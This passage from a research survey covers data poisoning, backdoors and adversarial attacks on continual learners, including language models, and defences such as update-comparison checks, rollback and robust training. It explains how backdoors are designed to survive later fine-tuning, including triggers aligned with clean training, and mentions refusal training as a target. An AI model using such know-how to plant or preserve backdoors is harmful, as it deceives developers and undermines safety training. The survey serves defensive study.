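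Liu and colleagues try to make a chosen error last by relying less on the first-stage model. Their attacker also uses CLIP, a public model trained on pictures and their captions, to push altered pictures towards the general appearance of the chosen class, such as skyscrapers. A perturbation that exploits quirks of the first-stage model stops working when those quirks disappear, but one that resembles a skyscraper is more likely to keep working as long as the learner recognizes skyscrapers. The attacker needs the first-stage model and the names of all the classes the learner will ever learn, but none of its training data.

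Averaged over nine learning methods, ten target classes and all ten stages, the new attack succeeded 50.1% of the time on CIFAR-100, compared with 32.5% for the best existing attack. On ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs in 100 classes, the figures were 29.7% and 20.8%. These averages include the first stage, where the attacker has the model itself and needs no transfer. Liu and colleagues report an average of 35.5% without that stage. This figure must combine the two data sets, whose joint average with the first stage is 39.9%, because removing the first stage could not lower the CIFAR-100 average that far, even if every first-stage attack had succeeded.

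Success also depended heavily on the target class. Across five learning methods on CIFAR-100, it averaged 87.2% for "bicycle" and 18.2% for "cloud", although Liu and colleagues write that it exceeded 50% for every target. The perturbations are also large, with a budget of 32 levels. Liu and colleagues describe them as imperceptible, but Umer and Polikar called their own frame perceptible at a lower strength. Halving the budget to 16 levels lowered success for "skyscraper" from 77.4% to 54.2%.

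How long the attack lasts depends partly on how well the learner remembers old classes. On CIFAR-100, it succeeded 9.4% of the time on a learner with no protection against forgetting, and 85.3% of the time on PodNet, which trains each new stage to imitate the one before. The unprotected learner averaged 26.2% accuracy on clean pictures, so it had probably forgotten the attacker's chosen class along with most of the others, and a model can't mistake a picture for a class it has forgotten. Protecting old classes from forgetting therefore also preserves the class the attacker wants the model to predict.

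### How long a planted backdoor lasts

Later training can also erase a backdoor, since the clean data does nothing to reinforce the model's response to the trigger. Guo and colleagues planted three existing kinds of backdoor in a learner with generative replay during the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks. On an example picture of a dog, one had stopped working by the second task, another by the third and the last by the fourth.

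These backdoors last because they use the parts of the network that later training changes least. In a test with a different replay method, 200 neurons that mattered to the first task changed by 0.05 on average over the next four tasks, compared with 0.36 for 200 neurons picked at random. The attacker chooses neurons by estimating their importance from the Fisher information, as EWC does. A backdoor that relies on the same parameters as an old task is likely to last as long as the model can still perform that task.

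One of the two designs interferes with only one task, and the others train normally. Its success rate ranged from 82% to 95% across 36 combinations of learning method, data set and network, over sequences of five or ten tasks. It also worked with a physical object as the trigger, succeeding 86% of the time with LwF and 82% with generative replay in photographs of real scenes containing an orange ball. The home robot's attacker could trigger the attack by leaving such a ball on the kitchen floor.

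These attackers need much more control than an attacker who only supplies images. One attack requires tampering with the code that computes the training loss, and the other requires running all the training for one task. The second kind of access can arise when a developer downloads a public model and continues training it, because a stranger did the earlier training.

The attacker in *Attack on Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2025) is much more limited. The attack targets prompt-based learners, which keep a large pretrained image network fixed and learn a small pool of "prompts", extra inputs that steer the network. Most of these learners select the prompts that best fit each picture. The attacker supplies correctly labelled pictures of one class, may alter at most 25 of them, and has no access to the model. The trigger makes the learner select prompts that lead to the attacker's class, whatever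 the picture shows.

The attacker develops the trigger on a surrogate learner with a different data set. The trigger then has to work on the victim and keep working while the victim learns from other suppliers, so the attacker keeps training the surrogate while adjusting the trigger. On a data set of 200 classes divided into 5, 10 or 20 tasks, the attack's success rate was between 93.8% and 99.8% in 17 of 18 combinations of learner and task sequence. The exception was 71.3%, for CODA-Prompt over 20 tasks. CODA-Prompt blends all its prompts instead of selecting a few, so the clean ones retain some influence. Narcissus, an older backdoor method, averaged only about 14% on one of the other learners after five tasks of bird pictures.

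The trigger is easier to see at test time than in the training data. It changes pixels by at most 16 levels in the poisoned pictures, but the attacker triples its strength when using it, so pixels can change by up to 48 levels.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested their triggered pictures on learners that had never seen any poison. A trigger optimized in the usual way fooled these clean learners between 34% and 97% of the time, so it was working as an ordinary evasion perturbation, and the poisoning contributed less than it seemed to. After they changed the loss used to create the trigger, it fooled clean learners 0% of the time. Other backdoor studies could usefully copy this check, because without it, it is hard to tell a backdoor that survives later training from a perturbation that transfers to any similar model.

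Neither group was trying to cause forgetting. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most about one point in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, and by an average of about four or five points in most of Guo and colleagues' tests.

### Language models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that poisons a language model's fine-tuning data to make the model lose a chosen earlier ability, then measures the loss on ordinary prompts against a run on clean data. Existing work covers related problems, mostly how long backdoors last.

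Guo and colleagues included one test on text, in which BERT, an early pretrained language model, learned to sort newsgroup posts in ten successive tasks. Their trigger was a baseball player's name, added to the end of a post about hockey to make the model classify it as baseball. The attack succeeded 93.4% of the time on average and 85% after the last task.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested three newer but still tiny models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker plants a backdoor in a model that judges the sentiment of sentences, publishes the model and has no further influence. A user then fine-tunes it on clean sentiment data, and after that on programming and mathematics. Simple backdoors kept less than 30% of their original success rate after both rounds. A method that edits the parameters directly kept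 74% to 100%, but it had initially succeeded only 49% to 69% of the time. The backdoor designed to last kept 99% to 100%. The attacker chooses its trigger so that clean training on the sentiment task moves the parameters in roughly the direction that strengthens the backdoor.

Those near-perfect figures come from users who also replayed clean sentiment examples while teaching the model to program and do mathematics. Cui and colleagues repeated the test on the largest model without replay:

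| Fine-tuning on programming and mathematics | Backdoor success (%) | Accuracy on sentiment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67 | 80.8 |
| With replay of clean sentiment examples | 100 | 87.8 |
| With some parameters frozen | 100 | 95.0 |

Both precautions against forgetting preserved the backdoor along with the sentiment task. The replayed examples were clean, so the user could not have avoided this by inspecting them. PodNet had the same problem with old perturbations. The fine-tuning that weakened the backdoor most also did the most damage to the sentiment task, which the user wanted to keep.

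Two other studies are relevant to how long poisoning lasts in language models. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a backdoor was mostly ineffective by the end of training if all the poisoned examples came at the beginning. Spreading them evenly through training made the backdoor most effective. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) studies low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. The paper treats the survival of a backdoor from pretraining as a defect of LoRA and looks for a version that overwrites the backdoor.

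Most researchers who poison language models try to preserve the models' general abilities. *PoisonForge* (2026) compared 12 models before and after poisoning 1% of the training data. Scores on three general benchmarks changed by one point on average and by at most 3.4 points, and the poisoned model did slightly better in 16 of the 36 comparisons. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how hard it would be to remove an ability deliberately.

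An obvious target for such an attack would be the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this training as another old task that a model can forget. Here too, a model can forget without an attacker, since fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken its refusals (*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, 2026).

*Layer of Truth* (2025) comes closest to showing induced forgetting. It continued a model's pretraining on text containing false facts, and a model with 3 billion parameters came to give Marseille as the capital of France. Much later in training, the model also stopped following instructions and began to write like a travel-forum user asking which neighbourhoods to stay in, while still naming Marseille. The poison was meant to implant the false fact, and the loss of instruction-following was incidental. Long training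 on raw text might have eroded that ability even without false facts, so we can't tell from this observation how much of the loss the poison caused.

An attacker might also not need to supply any training data. Privacy laws let people ask a company to delete their data, and one response is to train the model to unlearn it. The threat model in *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes an attacker who sends a flood of such requests to make the model collapse. The paper's results for a common unlearning method make this a reasonable worry. Unlearning everything at once did little harm to Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, but after 25 requests in sequence its accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep had fallen sharply. One reason is that requests with overlapping text repeatedly suppress the same common words. The experiment did not test requests chosen by an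 attacker to do as much damage as possible or to remove a particular ability. The paper's own method, which filters out redundant requests and limits which layers each deletion can change, preserved most of the model's abilities through hundreds of requests.

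## What a defender can detect, and when defence fails

The robot's maker wants to keep what the robot learns from clean bedroom pictures and reject what it learns from poisoned ones. Both kinds of training change the robot's parameters, and clean pictures of a bedroom that looks nothing like the kitchen may change them more than poisoned pictures would. If the maker rejected every task that caused a large change, the robot could learn only rooms like the ones it already knew.

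Hu and Duan (ICML 2026) study when a regularization-based learner can succeed despite this. They prove that in some situations no choice of penalty is enough, and they design defences for two other situations.

### A game between attacker and regularizer

In their model, tasks arrive one at a time. The attacker knows the learner's current parameters and the new data, and may change those data before training. The learner then updates its parameters:

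$$w_t=\arg\min_{w}\left\{\mathcal{L}_t(w)+\tfrac12\,(w-w_{t-1})^{\top}H_t\,(w-w_{t-1})\right\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the average loss on the data for task $t$, poisoned or not, and $w_{t-1}$ holds the parameters from the previous stage. The matrix $H_t$ sets how strongly the penalty resists change in each direction, and EWC is one way of choosing it. The defender controls only $H_t$. A very large $H_t$ freezes the parameters, which amounts to rejecting the task.

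The attacker tries to raise the model's excess risk, and the defender tries to lower it. Excess risk is how much worse the model does on all the tasks so far than the best single model would.

Hu and Duan describe attackers along three dimensions. The first is frequency. A frequent attacker poisons a constant fraction of the tasks, and an infrequent one poisons a fixed number. The second is the size of the change to each poisoned task, which they call unbounded if the attacker's budget grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks. The third is whether the changes shift the data's mean, as brightening every picture does. Brightening some pictures and darkening others at random leaves the mean unchanged.

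| Tasks poisoned | Size of each change | Shifts the mean? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant fraction | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee of convergence |
| Constant fraction | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee of convergence |
| Fixed number | Unbounded | Either | Converges if the learner checks consecutive updates |
| Constant fraction | Bounded | No | Converges, and faster with a robust regularizer |

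### What no regularizer can guarantee

The impossibility theorem covers the first two rows. It applies when the attacker poisons a constant fraction of the tasks, either with changes that shift the mean or with unshifted changes of unbounded size. Under either attack, there are problem instances in which no regularization-based method of the form above can guarantee convergence. Convergence means that the excess risk falls to zero as the number of tasks grows.

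The proof needs only a model with one parameter. Suppose the robot estimates the tilt of its own camera, which is really 10 degrees in every room. Each room supplies one noisy reading, and the robot blends it with its current estimate:

$$w_t=(1-c_t)\times\text{reading}_t+c_t\,w_{t-1}$$

The number $c_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and a stronger penalty brings it closer to 1. If an attacker adds $\Delta$ to every reading, the average error after $T$ rooms is

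$$\Delta+(w_0-w^{*}-\Delta)\prod_{t=1}^{T}c_t$$

where $w_0$ is the starting estimate and $w^{*}$ is the true tilt. The product shows how much of the starting estimate survives. If it shrinks to zero, the robot forgets its starting error but ends up wrong by $\Delta$. With $\Delta=4$, for instance, it settles on 14 degrees. If the product does not shrink to zero, the robot resists the attacker, but it also keeps part of its starting error when every reading is honest. No choice of penalties avoids both outcomes.

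If the attacker's changes are unshifted, the robot may be able to average out the noise they add. Averaging $T$ readings divides the noise's contribution to the squared error by at most $T$, so an attacker whose budget grows in proportion to $T$ cancels the reduction and keeps the error from falling to zero.

The second half of the theorem matters less for pictures, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker who alters a fixed number of pictures can't make the changes arbitrarily large. The first half needs only small changes, but small changes do limited harm in this example. If $\Delta$ is a tenth of a degree, the robot's estimate ends up wrong by a tenth of a degree. The theorem rules out a perfect result in the long run, but it doesn't determine how bad the result is after 20 tasks.

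The example also involves no forgetting, because every room has the same correct answer and there is no separate old task to damage. Hu and Duan argue that the impossibility carries over to tasks that differ, because identical tasks are a special case of the general problem. Their argument is right about guarantees, but we can't infer from it how easily an attacker can erase a particular old task.

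The theorem also doesn't cover replay, which Hu and Duan leave to future work. If the attacker shifts every reading by 4 degrees, replay can't help, because the data look exactly like honest readings from a camera tilted at 14. But if the attacker poisons only a third of the rooms, a robot that had stored its readings could take their median and get close to 10, whereas a robot that only blends each new reading into one estimate would be pulled towards 11.3. So a defence that uses stored data might succeed in some cases where regularization alone can't.

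### Comparing consecutive updates

If the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, the learner can try to find and discard them. The size of the latest update doesn't reliably show whether a task is poisoned, since a clean task that corrects an earlier attack can also cause a large update. Hu and Duan therefore combine the last two updates in a way that cancels the effect of everything before them.

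In the camera example, suppose $c_t$ is always one half. Twice the latest update minus the previous one then equals the difference between the last two readings, whatever the earlier estimate was.

| Situation | Estimates | Last two updates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attacks left the estimate at 14, then two honest readings of 10 | 14, 12, 11 | −2, −1 | 0 |
| The estimate is correct, then an honest reading of 10 and a poisoned one of 14 | 10, 10, 12 | 0, +2 | 4 |

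Both rows contain an update of 2 degrees, but only the attack produces a high score. For models with many parameters, the calculation uses matrices that describe the curvature of the loss on the last two tasks, and it is approximate unless the loss is quadratic.

The learner raises an alarm when the score is several times its recent average. It can't identify which of the last two tasks was poisoned, so it discards both, which can mean losing a clean task, and returns to the stage before them. For a model with a million parameters, the full check would also need to store about three trillion numbers. A cruder version ignores interactions between parameters, and its memory use grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

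The score still cannot distinguish an attack from a genuine change. If someone knocked the robot's camera so that it really tilted at 14 degrees, the score would also be 4. The method assumes that the best parameters for one task are fairly close to the best parameters for the next, and a large enough genuine change breaks that assumption. An attacker can also exploit the assumption by shifting the readings by one degree more in each room, which keeps every score small. This requires poisoning many tasks, and the theorem rules out a guarantee against frequent shifts.

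Hu and Duan prove that when an attacker poisons $K$ of $T$ tasks, the learner's error is at most proportional to $K^2/T$. Doubling the number of poisoned tasks can quadruple the error, but if $K$ stays fixed, the error shrinks toward zero as more tasks arrive. The guarantee applies to linear regression in which all the tasks share one correct set of weights and the attacker changes only the labels. It doesn't cover BrainWash, PACOL or the blur attacks, which change the inputs and not the labels.

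### A regularizer for constant noise

Rejecting poisoned tasks is useless if nearly all of them are poisoned, because the learner would have almost nothing left to learn from. For frequent attacks that are bounded and don't shift the mean, Hu and Duan change the penalty instead.

Some directions in parameter space respond much more than others to noise in the data, and the attacker does the most damage by concentrating the noise there. The robust regularizer sets the penalty in each direction to limit the damage if the attacker has poisoned every task in the worst possible way. This spreads the risk over a group of vulnerable directions, whereas with a penalty like EWC's, the most vulnerable direction can dominate the error.

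This defence speeds up a recovery that would happen anyway. In the special case that Hu and Duan solve completely, the attack's contribution to the error bound shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ with either penalty, but it starts from a lower level with the robust one. This proof, like the one for the check on updates, is for linear regression with altered labels.

### Ten poisoned tasks in a hundred

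Hu and Duan also ran experiments beyond the linear case. They divided CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks and trained a new output layer on top of a fixed, pretrained image network. They did the same with CIFAR-10, using a small network trained from scratch. In each sequence, they poisoned ten randomly chosen tasks with changes that shifted the mean.

The check detected all ten attacks on both data sets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the check stayed close to accuracy without an attack, while unprotected EWC and iCaRL learned more slowly. A developer who watched only overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 would probably have missed the attacks, because it showed little sign of them as they happened, but the check's score jumped each time.

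This is good evidence that the idea works outside linear regression, but the tasks may have been unusually easy to compare. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the same classes must recur across its 100 tasks. A move from kitchens to bedrooms, with entirely new objects, would be a harder test of whether the score stays low for honest changes. The theorem also defines "frequent" by what happens as the sequence gets longer, so ten tasks in a hundred can't be classed as frequent or infrequent.

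The closest evidence here about replay comes from iCaRL, which stores old examples. It did better than EWC when attacks were rare, which Hu and Duan attribute to the clean examples in its memory. Under frequent, unshifted attacks on CIFAR-100, it did much worse than the regularization-based methods. They blame its lack of a penalty, but poisoned examples may also have built up in its memory. Stored examples gave protection against a single poisoned task in experiments by Pawlak and colleagues, but that protection may not last under repeated attacks.

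### Testing each task, then rolling back

Pawlak and colleagues propose a simpler procedure. The maker saves a copy of the model before each task, trains on the task and runs a test for poison. If the test is positive, the maker restores the saved copy and skips the task. The procedure requires no old pictures and only one extra copy of the parameters.

Their test measures how much training changed the way the network processes the new pictures. It runs the pictures through the saved model and the newly trained one, and compares the average activations (the values a layer passes on) at each layer. The differences add up from the first layer to the last, and do so faster after training on poisoned data. The test summarizes this growth as an angle, and an angle steeper than clean training produces is a reason to suspect poisoning.

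To find out what clean training produces, the maker needs one early task known to be clean. Pawlak and colleagues trained on such a task from several random starting points and used the largest angle as the threshold. They also tried lower thresholds, which catch more attacks but flag more clean tasks.

| Threshold | Clean tasks flagged (%) | Uniform blur caught (%) | Bait blur caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
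| Largest clean angle | 2 | 80 | 60 |
| 90th percentile of clean angles | 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 75th percentile of clean angles | 20 | 95 | 80 |

With the largest angle as the threshold, the test classified 92.3% of tasks correctly when the attacks were uniform and 86.2% when they were bait. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a detector that never raised an alarm would still classify every clean task correctly. Pawlak and colleagues write that 92% of their test tasks were clean, so such a detector would score 92%. However, their published rates fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, on which it would score only 69%.

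The rates in the table are more useful than overall accuracy because they don't depend on what share of the tasks are poisoned. In a sequence of 100 tasks with eight attacks, a defender would get about two false alarms and catch about six of the attacks if they were uniform, or five if they were bait. If only one task in 100 were poisoned, most alarms would be false. With the 75th-percentile threshold, the maker would throw away about a fifth of all clean tasks, which few makers would accept. These figures all come from a small sample, in which the 2% false-alarm rate is one false alarm in 45 clean tasks.

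The honest tasks in this test were also very alike, each being ten classes from CIFAR-100. A delivery of night-time pictures might well trigger the alarm, and blurred pictures from an honest supplier with a dirty lens probably would too. Rolling back would still be sensible for the blurred pictures, because blur does the same damage whether or not anyone intended it. But rolling back after the night-time pictures would undo learning that the robot needs.

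No one has tried either detector on the subtler attacks. PACOL alters at most 5% of the pictures in a task, so its effect on average activations could easily be too small to notice. BrainWash alters every picture and badly disturbs new-task learning, which may make it easier to catch. An attacker who knew about the test could also keep the angle small by adding a term to the poisoning objective, much as the cautious version of BrainWash protects new-task accuracy.

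### Robustness can be forgotten

An attacker can also alter the robot's inputs after training. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on altered pictures with their correct labels so that small changes no longer fool it. Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* that when a continual learner trains on new tasks, it easily loses the robustness it gained on earlier ones.

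Ordinary BWT can fail to show the loss, because accuracy on unaltered pictures may stay high. *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* (2023) therefore computes BWT from accuracy under attack. If the robot recognized 60% of altered kitchen pictures just after learning the kitchen and 35% at the end, the kitchen would contribute −25 points, even if its accuracy on unaltered pictures had stayed at 90%.

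The same paper introduces FLAIR, which combines adversarial training with terms that keep the new model's behaviour close to the previous stage's. TABA, a similar method, stores examples near the boundaries between classes and mixes them into later training. Kim and Lee tested FLAIR, a version of FLAIR with more varied training pictures, and TABA against perturbations built on earlier stages. All three lowered the attacks' success on CIFAR-100, but the one-step attack built on stage 9 still succeeded nearly half the time on the final stage. Without these defences, the same attack had succeeded between 73% and 97% of the time, but that was on four other learners, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

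### Projection and robustness

Gradient projection methods preserve the model's outputs on old inputs, but not necessarily its robustness. In the two-weight model, clean training on the new task leaves the old prediction unchanged, so a projection method would allow the whole update. Yet an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can cause an error of 0.2 before that update and 0.4 after it.

Ru and colleagues' method, Double Gradient Projection (DGP), adds a second restriction: it protects not only the model's outputs on old inputs but also how fast those outputs change when the inputs change. If the second restriction were enforced strictly, the two-weight model couldn't learn anything new, because changing either weight alters its response to some input. DGP relaxes the restriction by protecting only the most important directions and by tracking the total effect of all the pixels instead of each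 one separately.

The literature gives two incompatible accounts of the conflict between projection and robustness. Ru and colleagues write that simply adding a defence to an existing continual learning method can seriously weaken its protection against forgetting. *SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) instead cites them as finding that projection itself makes a model easier to attack, but the accuracies it reproduces don't support this. On Split CIFAR-100, GPM, the projection method on which DGP builds, reached 34.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 12.6% for EWC and 10.3% for an unprotected learner.

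Their own results give some support to the original claim. When they combined EWC with the robust training described below, its accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 pictures was only 16.0%. EWC reached 56.8% in the experiments by Ru and colleagues, although they used a different network.

### Certified robustness, one task at a time

Adversarial training protects against the attacks used in training and perhaps others like them. SHIELD aims for a guarantee that covers every change within a given budget. It uses interval bound propagation, which passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once and calculates the lowest and highest output each layer could produce. In the two-weight model with weights (1, 1), the old input (1, 0) and a budget of 0.2, the output must lie between 0.6 and 1.4. A classifier's prediction is certified if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the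 highest possible score for every other class.

To prevent forgetting, SHIELD uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, to generate separate parameters for each task from a short list of numbers. Later training changes the hypernetwork, so a penalty keeps the parameters it generates for old tasks close to their old values. Krukowski and colleagues prove that a certified prediction survives later training if every class score changes by less than half the gap between the scores of the correct class and the closest other class. At the end of training on Split CIFAR-100, this condition held for 99% of the examples certified earlier.

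The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-100, in per cent. HNET uses a hypernetwork without the robust training.

| Setting | Learner | Clean | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | DGP | 67.2 | 39.2 | 36.6 |
| Task-incremental | SHIELD | 67.5 | 62.4 | 63.1 |
| Class-incremental | HNET | 21.2 | 13.5 | 10.6 |
| Class-incremental | SHIELD | 23.1 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

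In the task-incremental setting, SHIELD's gain over DGP under attack is large. DGP's clean figure is slightly uncertain, because Krukowski and colleagues swapped two columns of the original results that they believed had been mislabelled. A one-step attack lowered SHIELD's accuracy further, to 46.5%, which Krukowski and colleagues attributed to a mismatch between the attack's budget and the training budget of 0.005. That training budget is little more than one level out of 255, so the guarantee covers much smaller changes than most of the attacks described earlier.

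Nearly all of SHIELD's benefit depends on knowing which task an input belongs to. In the class-incremental setting, SHIELD tries the parameters for every task and picks the most confident answer. Its accuracy there is poor even without an attack. Projected gradient descent also did slightly more damage in this setting than AutoAttack, which should be the stronger attack. The 15.2% may therefore overstate how well SHIELD would withstand a determined attacker.

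SHIELD's guarantee concerns altered test inputs and does not directly cover poisoned training data. The half-gap condition suggests how poison could undo the guarantee, by making later training change the old tasks' scores more than clean training does. Krukowski and colleagues checked the condition only on clean sequences.

### Robust training for a language model

The clearest sign that language models forget robustness comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*. They used LoRA to train the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on six tasks in a row, from detecting anger in tweets to writing headlines. Without protection, forgetting averaged 3.4 points on ordinary inputs and 8.8 points on altered ones.

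The AdvCL method has three parts. The first trains the model on small worst-case changes to the numbers that represent each word, which makes its answers less sensitive to such changes. The second discourages the model from representing all of a task's inputs too similarly. The third alters some new-task inputs so that their representations move towards the average for the previous task.

Under five kinds of altered input, including random noise and changes to actual words, average performance rose from 37.5 to 44.2 and forgetting fell from 8.8 to 2.8. Performance is an average of accuracy on the classification tasks and a text-overlap score on the writing tasks. On ordinary inputs, it rose only from 55.2 to 56.6, which could easily be chance with 200 test examples per task. The gain under attack is harder to attribute to chance. Training took about 37.5% more computation.

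The first part alone raises performance under attack to 43.2, which accounts for most of the gain in robustness. But its strength needs careful tuning. Forgetting on ordinary inputs was 2.7 points at a strength of 0.10, 6.0 at 0.15 and 1.6 at 0.30. Because the pattern is irregular, a developer has little basis for choosing a strength for a new set of tasks.

AdvCL, like SHIELD, defends against changes made to inputs at test time, and nobody has tested either one on poisoned training data. Making a model less sensitive to small input changes might weaken a poisoner's perturbations, but it would not stop mislabelled examples and would probably do little against heavy blur.

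### Keeping old pictures for testing

The only direct check for forgetting is to test the robot on kitchen pictures that the maker has kept. Testing it on altered copies of the same pictures can also reveal lost robustness.

With more pictures, the maker can detect a smaller drop in accuracy. If the robot's measured accuracy is 78%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points with 100 pictures and 2.6 points with 1,000. A hundred pictures would easily reveal the 18.5-point loss that the bait attack caused on earlier CIFAR-10 tasks, but even 1,000 would barely reveal the 2.7-point loss that PACOL caused on the first CIFAR-10 task. The maker needs a set like this for every old task.

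Storage is a small obstacle for image classifiers, since a thousand uncompressed colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, take up about 150 megabytes. Privacy is a larger obstacle if the maker has promised to delete the family's photographs. Some defences that avoid storing pictures still raise a milder privacy problem. Krukowski and colleagues object that DGP has to store a large amount of gradient information for each task, which may be unacceptable when the task's data are sensitive.

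For some tasks, the maker can avoid the problem by photographing its own kitchen or buying pictures of other people's. Testing the robot on these pictures would miss a failure that affected only one family's unusual kettle, but it would show whether the robot had forgotten kettles in general.

The test pictures also have to be clean, so the supplier of the kitchen pictures should not be the only source of the kitchen test. Pictures replayed in training make a poor test, because the model may have memorized them. A maker who keeps 2,000 pictures therefore has to decide how many to replay to protect the old tasks and how many to reserve for testing.

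A fall in accuracy still doesn't reveal its cause, but the maker can investigate it with a saved copy of the previous stage. After seeing the robot's kitchen accuracy drop from 90% to 55%, the maker could restore that copy and train it on bedroom pictures from a second supplier. If kitchen accuracy then fell only to 80%, the first supplier's pictures would be the likely cause. This is close to the comparison with a clean run that researchers use, but it requires a second set of pictures and another round of training.

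Clean test pictures can't reveal a backdoor, and they don't help against an attacker who keeps the damage from each task within the range of ordinary forgetting. If the maker accepts a loss of up to 4 points per task, an attacker who can poison ten tasks in a row could lower the robot's kitchen accuracy by up to 40 points without triggering an alarm. The maker can prevent this by comparing each result with the original kitchen accuracy as well as with the previous stage, but must then decide how much forgetting to tolerate over the robot's life.
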